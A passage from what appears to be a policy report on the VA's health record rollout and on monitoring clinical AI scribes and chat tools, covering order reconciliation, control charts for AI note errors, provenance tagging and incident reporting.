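Approval covers one version of a tool at one point in time, but the vendor later updates the software, clinicians find new uses for it and the mix of patients changes. VA's wrong drug codes lasted 29 months because VA had no check that could find them, and they were discovered only when a clinician questioned a warning. An agency can look for such errors by counting what passes from one part of a system to another and by regularly checking a sample of what its AI writes.

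### Counting what was sent and what arrived

For orders, reconciliation can run as a daily routine:

1. Each night, a program lists every order that clinicians signed the day before and every order that reached a clinic's or department's list.
2. It matches the two lists by order number and keeps whatever has no match.
3. A named person at the hospital, with a named deputy, gets the unmatched orders in the morning.
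4. That person re-sends or cancels each one by a deadline, such as the same day for urgent orders and the next working day for the rest.
5. Any order past its deadline goes to a senior clinician.

Spokane's 11,043 lost orders averaged 44 a day. The number of unmatched orders should be close to zero, so a list of 44 would have stood out on the first morning after go-live. Matching each order individually matters because daily totals could have hidden the fault. If the hospital signed 3,000 orders a day, to use an illustrative figure, 44 would be 1.5 percent of them, probably less than the normal difference between a Monday and a Tuesday.

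At Spokane, though, the count would have sped up discovery by only a few days, since a technician reported the first lost order on the fourth day. Making someone responsible for clearing the stranded orders by a deadline would have helped more. By December 2020 Cerner could count those orders, yet the order for compression stockings from early that month was still unfilled in late May.

The count also has to cover every site. On 23 June 2022 the program's executive director told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning VA OIG had counted 522. The deputy secretary later said that 28 was Cerner's average for Spokane in May, and that Spokane had only five that day. Both figures could be right, but the lower one covered only the hospital with the most practice at clearing its queue. Most of the other orders were presumably at hospitals that had switched systems that spring.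 A useful daily report would give the total for each site and the age of the oldest item, because five orders from last winter are a much bigger problem than five from this morning.

The same method works wherever one part of a system hands something to another. The owners and deadlines below are suggestions.

| Hand-off | What to compare | Who clears the differences | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
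| Order to clinic | Orders signed and orders on the clinic's list | The clinic's lead scheduler | Next working day |
| Missed appointment to rebooking | Appointments marked "no show" and entries in the request queue | Scheduling supervisor, mental health first | Same day |
| Prescription to the other record system | A sample of patients' drugs in the Federal EHR and in VistA | A pharmacist | Same day if a drug is missing or wrong |
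| Test result to doctor | Results completed and results in the doctor's inbox | Laboratory or imaging lead | Same day if abnormal |
| AI scribe to chart | Visits recorded and notes signed in the right patient's chart | Clinic manager | Two working days |

An order can reach the right list and still go unscheduled, so the hospital should also count orders that have arrived but have no appointment after, say, two weeks. That number will never be zero, because some patients move away or don't answer the phone, so staff can judge it only by comparing it with what was normal before.

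### Measuring before the switch

A baseline measures how things worked under the old system, and an agency usually gets one chance to take it. VA never took one for unfilled orders, but it eventually set baselines for the program as a whole. During the pause, it chose nine metrics from data it already had, and it began reporting on them in September 2024, almost four years after Spokane went live. In March 2025, GAO found that one metric still had no baseline or target. VA supplied both in September 2025, seven months before the Michigan hospitals switched, and GAO closed its recommendation.

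| Metric | Baseline | Target | Result reported in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who agree the system lets them provide quality care | 7% (2022) | 27% | 23% |
| Time in the record per primary care patient | None from VistA; 40 to 275 minutes at go-live | 35 to 45 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Hospitals' share of their region's workload | 13.5% (2019) | Above 13.5% | 14.6% |
| Income collected, against the amount expected | Varies by site | 100% | 72% |
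| Clinicians' productivity | Each site's own, before go-live | 100% of baseline | 78% to 107%; one site of five met it |
| Incident-free time | Above 95% | Above 95% for three months running | 97.6% |
| Crashes, for the tenth of users counted | Under 10 | Under 10 a day for three months running | 2.5 |
| Days to resolve a problem ticket | 5.7 (June 2023) | 5 or fewer | 6.1 |
| Days to resolve a change request | 80, set in 2025 | 80 or fewer | 142 |

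Productivity is the best designed of the nine metrics because VA compares each hospital's productivity with its own level before the switch. Spokane was at 107 percent of its old level and Walla Walla at 78 percent. Workload and income are the only other metrics that use figures from before go-live, so the metrics with a baseline all concern volume and money.

The other measures are harder to interpret. VA had no comparable VistA figure for time spent in the record, so meeting the target can't show whether doctors now spend longer per patient than before. The 7 percent for quality of care comes from a survey of people already using the new system. VA set its target 20 points higher, so it could meet the target with nearly three-quarters of staff still not agreeing.

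None of the nine metrics counts undelivered orders, late appointments or harm to patients. Incident-free time comes closest, but it reflects only reported incidents. The metrics also could not capture users' concerns. Of the 71 users GAO interviewed in 2023 and 2024, 58 thought the system had increased risks to patients. On whether its health data were accurate, 37 disagreed and 19 agreed. GAO cautions that these interviews don't represent all users. However, in 2022 it had recommended that VA set measures and goals for the quality of the data it moved into the new system, and that recommendation was still open in August 2026.

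VA can still do better at the roughly 150 medical centers that use VistA. In the three months before each go-live, and again afterward, staff could measure how many orders lead to an appointment within two weeks, how many missed mental health visits get the required calls, and how quickly doctors open abnormal results. Some hospitals that are not switching should take the same measurements in the same months. Otherwise, the effects of a staffing shortage could be mistaken for a software fault, or could hide one.

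For a scribe, the baseline can be the clinicians' own notes that reviewers scored during testing. For the chat tools, reviewers would have to score notes written before staff had access to the tools, which would work only if those visits left enough of a record to check the notes against.

### What to watch once AI is in use

Hospital guidance from 2025 and 2026 consistently calls for checking AI after approval. ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), one of the SAFER Guides from the federal health IT office, recommends that hospitals designate staff to monitor their record systems continuously. It also says AI developers, record vendors and hospitals should share responsibility for AI safety according to their ability and resources. Duke-Margolis (2026), Duke University's health policy institute, recommends monitoring fairness and usability as well as performance, with clear ownership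 for as long as the tool is in use.

Vendors and hospitals can divide the work of monitoring, but each check needs one named person responsible for it, because when responsibility is shared, it is easy for nobody to do the check. VA's deputy secretary called the unattended queue in Spokane "a shared failure of process, not technology", meaning that VA and Cerner had both failed to watch it.

There is less agreement on how often to check. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, including VA's, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, and periodic ones for tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". Scaling the effort to the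 risk is sensible, but this division would give AI scribes only periodic checks, although VA classes them as high-impact. An agency should set the frequency according to how the tool's text will be used.

For AI that writes notes or summaries, five checks cover most of what can go wrong:

- **Sampled review.** Each week, software picks signed notes at random, and reviewers compare the AI's draft and the final note with the recording or transcript. The hospital has to keep those sources long enough for the reviewers to use them. For a chart summary the source is the chart itself.
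- **Edits.** Software can measure how much each clinician changes the draft before signing. This is cheap and covers every note.
- **Overrides.** For tools that give alerts, the hospital counts how often staff dismiss them. A sudden rise suggests false alarms. The wrong drug codes set off false interaction warnings, so a count of dismissed warnings among patients with prescriptions from both record systems might have exposed them sooner. Across all VistA patients, the rise would probably have been too small to notice.
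- **Patient groups.** A scribe may do worse with patients whose speech a stroke has affected, or with two people talking at once, while its average stays the same.
- **Fixed cases.** Each week, staff run the same set of old cases through the live tool. If the results get worse, the tool has changed. If they hold steady while the sampled reviews get worse, the cause is more likely to be the patients or the way staff use the tool.

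If clinicians edit less of each draft over time, the tool may be improving, or they may have stopped reading the drafts. Only the sampled reviews can show which is happening.

| Edits by clinicians | Errors that reviewers find in drafts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | The tool has improved |
| Falling | Steady or rising | Clinicians are checking less carefully |
| Rising | Steady | Changes of style, or new users |
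| Rising | Rising | The tool has got worse, and clinicians are noticing |

The time between opening a draft and signing it is another clue to whether the clinician read it. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word note. A clinician who regularly signs such notes within 15 seconds isn't reading them.

Most organizations still rely on manual audits to monitor clinical AI. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a nonprofit, warns that no off-the-shelf tools continuously track performance, split it by patient group and detect drift, a gradual change in how well a tool works. IHI's minimum is a fixed schedule, specified metrics and a threshold that triggers action. Radiology is somewhat ahead. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes a method that signals in real time when confidence in a radiology tool's output is low. This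 signal can reach the clinician before anyone acts on the result, whereas a weekly audit finds the error afterward.

### A control chart for AI notes

The threshold should catch real changes without making staff investigate ordinary variation. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, provides such a threshold. Staff plot the same measurement each week and investigate when it crosses a limit calculated from the baseline.

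Suppose reviewers check 500 randomly chosen drafts a week, and during the baseline period 4 percent needed correction. That is 20 notes in a typical week, but chance alone will produce 15 in some weeks and 26 in others. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, where *p* is the baseline rate and *n* the number of notes:

limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/500) ≈ 0.066

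The limit is about 6.6 percent, or 33.1 notes. A week with 34 or more notes needing correction triggers an investigation.

How quickly the chart works depends on how much worse the tool has become:

| True share of notes needing correction | Chance that a given week triggers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 0.2% | About nine years between false alarms |
| 5% | 4.5% | 22 weeks |
| 6% | 25% | 4 weeks |
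| 8% | 86% | Just over a week |

The chart detects a doubling almost at once but is poor at detecting slow drift. Many organizations therefore also investigate when eight weeks in a row are above the baseline, even if none reaches the limit. At a true rate of 5 percent, about four weeks in five would be above the baseline.

There is also a lower limit of about 1.4 percent. If reviewers find six or fewer notes in a week, the tool may have improved sharply, but someone should first check that the reviewers were still reading carefully.

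The baseline needs more notes than a single week provides. If 4 percent of 500 notes need correction, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.3 to 5.7 percent. With 2,000 notes at the same rate, the range narrows to 3.1–4.9 percent. Staff should then keep the baseline fixed, because if they recalculate it every month from recent results, a tool that gets slightly worse each month will always look normal. They should reset it only for a known reason, such as a new version that has passed its tests, and write down why.

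When a vendor updates an AI tool, staff need to do extra reviews right away. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a clear channel for learning about updates so that staff know when these reviews are needed.

A problem that affects a small group of patients can go unnoticed in the weekly figure. Suppose 5 percent of the notes concern patients with impaired speech, and the share of those notes needing correction triples from 4 to 12 percent. The overall rate rises only from 4 to 4.4 percent, or from 20 notes a week to 22, which is too small a change to trigger an alert. Over a quarter, though, the sample includes about 325 notes from this group. The limit for that many notes is about 7.3 percent, or 24 notes, and reviewers would expect 39 at the higher rate. A quarterly chart for each group would almost certainly catch the problem, but by then the patients would have had up to three months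 of worse notes. Reviewers can shorten the wait by deliberately checking more notes from the groups they are worried about and leaving the extra ones out of the main chart.

Individual hospitals have the same problem. If the 500 notes came evenly from the 75 or so medical centers that have Abridge's scribe, each would supply fewer than seven a week.

Serious errors are too rare for this kind of chart. If the pilot showed that at most one signed note in 1,000 contains one, reviewers checking the final versions of 500 notes a week should find no more than about one every two weeks. The hospital should investigate each one.

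### Marking the text that AI wrote

Everything above assumes that staff know which notes AI helped to write, but VA doesn't know this for notes drafted in the chat tools. VA OIG concluded that without a way to tag or trace such text, VA cannot readily detect patterns or investigate safety events. The inspectors noted that VA's protocols for the scribe included a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns, and were concerned that clinicians were using the chat tools without either.

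A provenance tag is a mark in the record showing that AI produced a piece of text, with the tool and version. To be useful, it needs several things from the software:

- The AI tool creates the tag when it writes the text, and includes the version, the prompt, the time, the user and the source material.
- The record system stores the tag as data that staff can search, attached to the passage itself. A line at the foot of the note reading "AI-assisted" doesn't show which sentences came from the tool.
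- The system keeps the original draft, so that a reviewer can see what the clinician changed.
- The tag stays with the text when someone copies it into a later note or sends it to another hospital. At VA it also has to survive the trip between VistA and the Federal EHR, and the wrong drug codes are a warning about how data can change on that route.

FHIR, the widely used standard for exchanging health records, already has a format for recording who or what produced an entry, so agencies wouldn't have to invent one. The harder job is getting each product to record that information and each receiving system to keep it.

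If these parts work, VA could answer a request such as "find every note drafted with version 3 in May" in minutes. Without tags, staff who learned of a fault in that version would have to search every note from the month.

The scribe could apply tags automatically because it is designed to write notes. But when a clinician copies text from VA GPT or Copilot Chat into the chart, ordinary pasting carries over only the words, so the record system treats the note as if the clinician had typed it.

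An agency could ask clinicians to tick a box when a note includes text from a chat tool, but busy people forget, and those most worried about criticism have the strongest reason not to tick it. A button in the chat tool that sends text to the chart would be better, because it saves the clinician a step and can tag the text. For text that staff still paste, the agency could compare each day's chat output with the notes the same user signed that day and flag long matching passages. That requires access to the chat logs. VA runs VA GPT itself, but for Copilot Chat, access would depend on what the supplier makes available.

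Matching would catch most wholesale pasting. It would miss text that a clinician retypes, rewrites heavily or gets from a chatbot on a personal phone. It would also miss cases where a doctor reads an AI summary, overlooks an allergy because the summary omitted it, and then writes the note by hand. VA should therefore treat a tag as good evidence that AI helped with a note, but the lack of one as very weak evidence that it didn't, and incident investigators will still have to ask clinicians whether they used AI.

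### When reviewers miss errors

The control chart measures the errors reviewers find, which can differ from the errors in the notes. Checking the twentieth well-written note of the afternoon is dull, and after weeks of mostly correct drafts, reviewers can start to trust the tool and look only for obvious mistakes. The same pressures lead clinicians to sign notes without reading them.

Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the notes that need correction, and the monitoring chart shows them correcting a steady 4 percent of all notes. The true rate is then about 4.4 percent. Over the next year the tool gets worse and the true rate climbs to 6.7 percent, while reviewers tire and catch only 60 percent of the faulty notes. The chart still shows 4 percent, although the share of faulty notes has risen by half.

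Testers can plant known errors before approval, and the method also works for monitoring. If staff mix ten notes with planted errors in among the 500 each week, reviewers see 40 in a month. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of errors would find about 36 of them, and reviewers who catch 60 percent would find about 24, which is a big enough difference to act on. The planted errors should look like real ones, such as a missing allergy or a dose from an old prescription, and staff must keep the altered copies out of patients' charts.

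As in testing, reviewers are more likely to notice an omission if they listen to the recording and write down what the note must contain before they read it. That takes longer, so a hospital might do it for one note in ten. A second reviewer should score some of the notes without seeing the first reviewer's marks, because two people often disagree about what needs correction, and a change of reviewer can change the charted results as much as a change in the tool.

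### Paying for the work

If each note again takes about ten minutes, reviewing 500 notes a week takes 83 hours, or about two full-time reviewers. They need clinical training, and someone with statistical skills has to run the charts. The review time looks modest next to the possible savings. If the scribe saved each of its 4,000 users the 10 hours a month that VA estimated for the VA GPT pilot, it would save 40,000 hours a month, and the reviewers would use less than 1 percent of that. VA would need more reviewers to see problems closer to where they happen. It had 18 regional networks in 2025, and a separate weekly chart for each would take about 38 reviewers.

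Ordinary software also needs people to monitor it. Spokane's staff spent 165 hours monitoring the unknown queue, a little over six hours a week. If all 170 medical centers spent that much time, VA would need the equivalent of 27 full-time employees to monitor one queue. When a hospital doesn't have extra staff, the time comes out of patient care, and a senior leader in Spokane warned that any additional demand "ultimately reduces access to care".

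In October 2021 a VHA briefing predicted that each new site would have to manage the queue for at least a year after go-live, and concluded that Cerner and the program office should monitor it with local staff from the first day. By 2022, leaders at the hospitals using the system told inspectors that after they had set up the process with the National Center for Patient Safety, nobody from the program office or VHA had been involved in the continuing work. The budget for each go-live should therefore include a year of monitoring, with named staff at the hospital and a named contact in the national office.

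Hospitals have plenty of advice on organizing the work. In May, CHAI (2026) published governance playbooks covering eight domains, and the Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, with monitoring among its standards. But Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate does not validate individual tools. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports that Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first to earn it and says it traces every AI tool as in a hospital survey. That is good evidence of an organized process, but it doesn't show how often a tool makes errors. A health system considering the same scribe would learn more from a year of control charts.

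Medicare's quality programs include a measure based on the SAFER Guides, but according to ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), the measure still uses the 2016 versions. A hospital can therefore meet it without considering the AI practice that ONC added in 2025. For now, agencies that want this monitoring will mostly have to decide on their own to pay for it. The easiest time to do that is when they approve the tool, before anyone has spent the money it saves.

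## Reporting incidents and reviewing harm

Sampling and control charts catch the failures that an agency has thought to look for. Nurses, pharmacists and patients discover others when they notice something odd, and what happens next depends on where they report it. VA had two places to report a problem with its new record system, and nothing formally connected them.

### Tickets and safety reports

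A radiology technician reported Spokane's first lost order in a trouble ticket to Cerner. VA OIG's *Ticket Process Concerns and Underlying Factors Contributing to Deficiencies* (2022) explains that staff could phone Cerner's service desk or use either of two websites. Each ticket became either an incident, meaning something had stopped working, or a change request, meaning someone wanted the software to work differently. Users placed more than 38,700 tickets in the first five months, about 240 a day. Spokane had treated about 35,000 patients in the previous year.

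The other channel is the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA adopted in 2018 (Defense Health Agency, 2024). A patient safety manager at the hospital reads each report and judges how badly the event could have hurt someone and how likely it is to happen again.

| | Trouble ticket | Patient safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | The supplier's service desk | The hospital's patient safety manager |
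| What they want to know | What is wrong with the software | What happened to the patient, and why |
| What sets its priority | How much of the system is affected and how long users can wait | How severe the harm is and how often it may recur |
| What they may not know | Whether a patient was harmed | Which software fault was behind the event |

The last row shows how a fault can be recorded in one channel without the staff handling the other knowing about it. A service desk treats one missing x-ray order as a small problem for one user, while a safety manager may take a late x-ray for a scheduler's mistake. In Columbus, an administrator had reported the missed-appointment fault to Oracle, but the hospital connected it to a patient's death only after working through a list of everyone affected.

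VA OIG's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System* (2024) found no formal process for linking safety reports to major performance incidents (the contract's term for outages, severe slowdowns and similar failures). When the auditors asked for linked reports, four of the five hospitals then using the system provided some. Hospital staff had to search the reports by hand for words that suggested a link, so the auditors could not validate the number of linked reports. VA told the auditors in July 2024 that it had developed a better way to link them. VA OIG closed its recommendation on the issue on 13 March 2026, four weeks before the Michigan hospitals went live.

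Problems reported through the ticket system could also go unresolved. The inspectors reviewed 221 tickets about medication, of which Cerner had closed 77 percent and canceled 9 percent by the end of March 2021. A third of the closed tickets had no documented resolution, compared with only 1 percent of those closed among 210 tickets about coordinating care. The service desk had no copy of the software as Spokane's staff saw it, and it closed some tickets because it could not reproduce the problem. One user filed five tickets asking for an alert when a referral's status changed, and Cerner closed or canceled all five. The note on one mentioned improvements due in July, more than four months away.

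Staff told VHA's acting head that their tickets went into a "black hole." Some stopped filing tickets and found workarounds instead, so those faults went unrecorded in both reporting channels.

An agency could link its reporting channels by asking on both forms whether the problem could have affected a patient. If the answer is "yes" or "don't know", the software would copy the report to the other channel under a shared number, and neither side could close it alone. If one in 20 of Spokane's tickets had been copied to safety staff, they would have had 12 more to read each day. That is a heavy load for a small hospital, and a reason to send extra safety staff to each go-live.

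### Scoring an incident

VHA scores safety events to decide which to investigate first. The severity definitions below come from its 2020 guidebook, and the scores come from an older version of the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*. A score of 3 means the highest risk.

| Severity | Frequent | Occasional | Uncommon | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic:** death or permanent loss of function | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
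| **Major:** permanent decrease in function, disfigurement, surgery or inpatient care | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Moderate:** longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Minor:** no injury and no extra care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Frequent" means the event may happen several times a year, and "remote" means it may happen once in five to 30 years. If nobody has the data, the instructions allow an educated guess. According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis*, the score helps determine whether the hospital must carry out a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why the event happened.

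For the new record system, VHA added a third rating, for detectability, that ranged from very easy to very difficult. This was an improvement because staff can work around a serious fault if they can see it. VHA rated the unknown queue as major, frequent and very difficult to detect. That combination called for immediate steps to prevent harm, a plan to deal with the risk, and continued monitoring until the software changed.

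The summary with these ratings dates from November 2021, a year after the technician's ticket. Cerner had removed the unlinked locations from the menu by then, so the formal score did little to speed up that repair. Someone should score a suspected fault within days of the first ticket, guessing the frequency if necessary, and revise the score as evidence comes in.

A fault can also get a high rating and still not be fixed. Case told Congress that safety problems VHA's own team had identified in Spokane were still a concern in Columbus after its switch in April 2022. Before each new site goes live, it should therefore get a list of the highly rated faults, with either evidence that each one is fixed or the name of a person who will monitor it.

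### Finding the patients already affected

A look-back review is a search of past cases, after a fault is found, to identify patients who were harmed or are still at risk. In VHA's review of the unknown queue, clinicians assessed each order for harm from the delay, physicians reviewed some orders a second time, and hospital staff arranged the care that patients still needed. Among 1,286 orders from 273 clinicians, the reviewers found 149 harm events, about one for every nine orders. VA OIG reports that the number of major harms rose from one to two in July 2022, after a clinician at the hospital assessed another case. There were more orders than patients, since one patient had 29 orders in the queue.

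Starting with the cases most likely to involve harm is the right way to help patients quickly, but it can't show how much harm there was overall. VHA could also have reviewed a random sample of the remaining orders. If clinicians had checked 300 of them and found no harm, VHA could have been reasonably confident that the harm rate across all the remaining orders was below about 1 percent. If they had found 30 harm events, VHA would have had strong grounds to review every order.

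From Spokane's go-live to 8 May 2022, staff at the first three hospitals filed 1,134 reports of safety events related to the new system. VHA found that one involved catastrophic harm and two involved major harm, and noted that it might reclassify one of the major cases as catastrophic. At its early rate, Spokane alone produced more tickets in five days than the three hospitals produced safety reports in those 18 months. Most tickets surely had nothing to do with patient safety, but the gap suggests that a safety manager who read only the reports would miss a lot.

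VHA's counts are hard to reconcile. In November 2021 its staff told the deputy secretary that they had completed 1,225 reviews of safety events and that more than 2,000 were still waiting. Six months later the total was 1,134 reports. The earlier figure may have included orders from the queue, but the OIG did not verify VHA's data. An agency should define what it is counting (reports, orders, events or patients) before it publishes a number. Otherwise nobody can tell whether things are getting better.

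A look-back for AI is harder because no list of affected notes exists. If an AI scribe had a fault for six weeks while writing 50,000 notes a month, reading all 75,000 notes at ten minutes each would take 12,500 hours. If the hospital has kept the recordings, software can pick out visits in which someone mentioned, for example, a drug allergy that is missing from the note. Clinicians would then start with patients who have since received that drug. If the hospital has deleted the recordings, staff may have to ask the patients.

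### Why VA has no reports of AI errors

The joint reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and the OIG's inspectors found none that mentioned AI. This is mostly because of how reports are made. The form has no AI category, so a safety manager may file an event under what happened to the patient without recording that a chatbot was involved. The center's AI lead told the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet." WMAR-2 News reported that clinicians had to work out for themselves how, or whether, to report such problems.

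The person who notices an error may also not know that AI wrote the text. The illustration below starts with 600 serious errors a year in signed notes, based on an error rate of 0.1 percent and 50,000 notes a month. The shares are guesses.

| What has to happen | Share | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | 1 in 5 | 120 |
| That person suspects AI | 1 in 4 | 30 |
| They file a safety report | 1 in 10 | 3 |
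| The report mentions AI | 1 in 2 | 1.5 |

If such reports averaged 1.5 a year, a search of a full year's reports would have a better than one in five chance of finding none. VA's real numbers could be much better or worse. The inspectors had also finished collecting evidence by early February 2026, when the scribe pilot was about four months old and covered only ten medical centers. Their search is weak evidence even about the scribe, and it can't show whether the chat tools are safe.

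In 2025, VHA's National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. After the OIG's early warning in January 2026, the center planned to add the category in a coming update, write a standard definition of an AI safety error and teach staff to report such errors. In VA's most recent official account, dated May 2026, this work was still under way, with a target of April 2027.

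The Defense Health Agency now has its own reason to want the category. It tested an AI scribe from 31 October to 11 December 2025 and then introduced it in military hospitals and clinics worldwide, according to its *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026).

Adding "AI" to the list of causes may not be enough. If staff can choose only one cause, they will usually choose "medication error" over "AI" when both apply. It would be better to ask separately whether AI helped produce any text or advice involved, with "don't know" as a possible answer. Until the update arrives, VHA could ask staff to type an agreed phrase such as "AI involved" in the description to make these reports searchable.

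### What an AI incident report needs

An invented case shows what the report should contain. A veteran tells a primary care doctor that penicillin once made their throat swell. The scribe leaves this out of the draft, the doctor signs the note, and nobody adds the allergy to the patient's list. Nine days later a colleague prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The pharmacist asks about allergies, hears about the swelling and stops the prescription.

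| Field | Entry in this case | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The clinic's ambient scribe | Record system |
| Version | The version number and its installation date | Provenance tag |
| Prompt or input | Recording of the visit; primary care note template | IT staff |
| Output | Draft with no mention of the allergy | Record system, if it keeps drafts |
| What the clinician did | Signed after 40 seconds without editing | System log and the doctor |
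| Outcome | No harm; patient received a different antibiotic | Pharmacist |

The pharmacist knows the outcome and how it was discovered, but probably not which version of the scribe the clinic uses or even that it uses one. The form should ask the person reporting for two or three sentences and leave the other fields to the software and the safety manager. For a chat tool, someone also has to save the prompt and the pasted text from the user's chat history. No one could reproduce the error from a report that reads only "AI left out an allergy."

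Under VHA's older instructions, reviewers rate a close call like this one by its most likely worst outcome. Another swollen throat could put the patient in the hospital, which would be rated major. A cautious reviewer might rate it catastrophic, because a severe reaction to penicillin can kill.

If the clinic's hospital produces 670 scribe notes a month and patients mention a new allergy in 3 percent of visits, that is about 20 new allergies a month. A scribe that missed one in 40 would miss about six a year. That counts as frequent and scores 3 for frequency, which would justify a root cause analysis even though the scribe gets 39 allergies in 40 right. The omissions would also be very difficult to detect, because a note that leaves out an allergy looks like the note of a patient who has none.

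If the patient had taken the amoxicillin and had only a mild rash, the same instructions would rate the event by the harm that occurred. It would count as minor and score 1, lower than if the pharmacist had prevented it. Guidance from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, avoids this by rating the actual or potential harm, whichever is worse. That rule is better for AI because the next patient whose allergy goes missing may have a worse reaction.

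Another limit of the scale at this volume is that "frequent" covers anything from several events a year upward, so an error that happens six times a year gets the same rating as one that happens daily. Safety staff should write the estimated number of events next to the score.

From there, the steps to a corrected system are:

1. **The same day,** the pharmacist tells the prescriber, and the first doctor corrects the note and the allergy list.
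2. The safety manager saves the recording, the draft and the signed note before any routine deletion, and opens a ticket with the vendor under the same number.
3. Staff look back for other patients whose allergies the scribe dropped.
4. Investigators work out each cause. The note template may have no heading for allergies, and the doctor may have been signing notes without reading them. Those causes need different repairs.
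5. After the repair, testers add this visit to the fixed cases that they run every week, and reviewers check a fresh sample of notes that mention allergies.
6. The safety manager tells the pharmacist what changed, and only then closes the report and the ticket.

The sixth step costs a few minutes, and Spokane's staff stopped filing tickets partly because nobody did the equivalent for them.

### Reporting outside the agency

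A hospital that sees an error once may dismiss it as a fluke, but combined reports from 50 hospitals using the same AI scribe would show a pattern. Outside channels could collect those reports, though they differ in what they cover.

| Channel | Who reports | Would it receive the allergy case? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Hospitals and manufacturers must; anyone may | Probably not, unless someone volunteers it |
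| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals, voluntarily and without being identified | Yes, if the hospital takes part |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Health care providers, voluntarily | Yes, if someone sends it |
| Norway's alerts to its health regulator | Health services must; patients and relatives may | No, because the patient was not harmed |

FDA requires a hospital to notify both the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days when a medical device may have caused a death. The hospital must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must also tell FDA about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These duties apply only to medical devices, so they may not cover note-writing tools and are even less likely to cover chat tools.

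The Joint Commission and CHAI's 2025 guidance includes "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events among its seven elements, as VA OIG notes. Blinding removes the sender's identifying details, which should make hospitals more willing to take part. But nobody can then ask the sender which version or prompt was involved, so the form has to collect that information at the start, or a trusted intermediary has to keep a record of who sent each report.

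ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates safety problems with medical equipment, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). It intends to investigate the reports as well as collect them (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). For a scribe or a chat tool, this looks like the most practical American option, because it covers AI errors in patient care and doesn't depend on FDA's definition of a device. It's too new to have a record, and it will depend on hospitals reporting voluntarily.

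Norway requires health services to alert the national regulator promptly when a patient unexpectedly dies or is very seriously injured, whether the cause was a drug, a surgeon or a record system. Under this rule, the regulator received 43 alerts connected with the Helseplattformen record system. The rule would also cover a death after an AI error, though staff would still have to recognize that AI was involved. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover close calls.

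Federal law makes VA's root cause analyses confidential. VA would probably have to keep them to itself and send outside bodies the technical facts that other hospitals most need (the tool, version, input and output).

### Under-reporting and blame

Reporting to VA's joint system is voluntary, so the number of reports depends on how willing staff are to file them as well as on how many errors occur. An agency can estimate how many errors go unreported by comparing reports with its sampled reviews. If the reviews imply 50 serious errors a month in signed notes and staff report two of them, the reporting rate is 4 percent. Managers should want that rate to rise, and they will get fewer reports if they treat an increase as bad news.

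A report button inside the AI scribe would help, since a busy clinician is unlikely to open a second program to describe an error they have just corrected. Even corrected errors are worth reporting, because close calls are far more common than harm and give an agency the chance to act before anyone is hurt.

VHA's approach to blame is sound in principle. Its safety reviews look for causes in the system, while criminal or deliberately unsafe acts can still lead to discipline, as Defense Media Network explains. AI makes that distinction harder to maintain, because a clinician who signed a faulty draft did make a mistake, and VA's leaders have emphasized that users are responsible for what they do with the chat tools. VA's planned guidance will also include penalties for misuse. These may be needed for someone who repeatedly ignores the rules, but they give a doctor who used a chat tool in an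 unapproved way and then found a dangerous omission a strong reason not to report it. VA should promise, in the same document as the penalties, that an honest report won't lead to punishment unless the act was deliberately unsafe.

Suppliers' employees also need protection, because they often see a fault first. A former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). Whether or not her allegation is true, a direct route to the National Center for Patient Safety would let suppliers' staff raise a warning without relying on a supervisor to pass it on.

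### Telling the patient

Under VHA's 2018 directive on disclosing adverse events, who tells the patient depends on how serious the event was. The treating clinician tells the patient about most harm as part of ordinary care. If the event involves death or serious injury, hospital leaders join the clinicians in a formal meeting with the patient or family. A separate process covers events that affect many patients at once. The directive does not require staff to disclose close calls.

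AI complicates this because the clinician who discovers an error may work at a different hospital from the clinician who signed the note, and each may assume the other will tell the patient. A simple rule would be that the clinician currently treating the patient tells them, and the hospital that wrote the note corrects it and confirms the correction in writing.

In the allergy case, the pharmacist has already discussed part of the problem with the veteran. Someone should still tell the veteran that the allergy was missing from the record, that software drafted the note, and that the list is now correct. The directive would leave this to the clinician's judgment, but telling the veteran is useful because they were at the original visit and may be the only person who can say whether the scribe left out anything else.

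## Vendor contracts, software changes and outages

To investigate why an AI scribe left an allergy out of a note, a hospital needs the software version, the draft it produced and any similar complaints from other customers. The vendor holds much of this information, and a hospital can count on getting it only if the contract requires it. VA signed its record system contract in 2018 without securing comparable information about the Federal EHR. Six years later, it still relied on the vendor to report the vendor's own failures.

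### What the auditors counted

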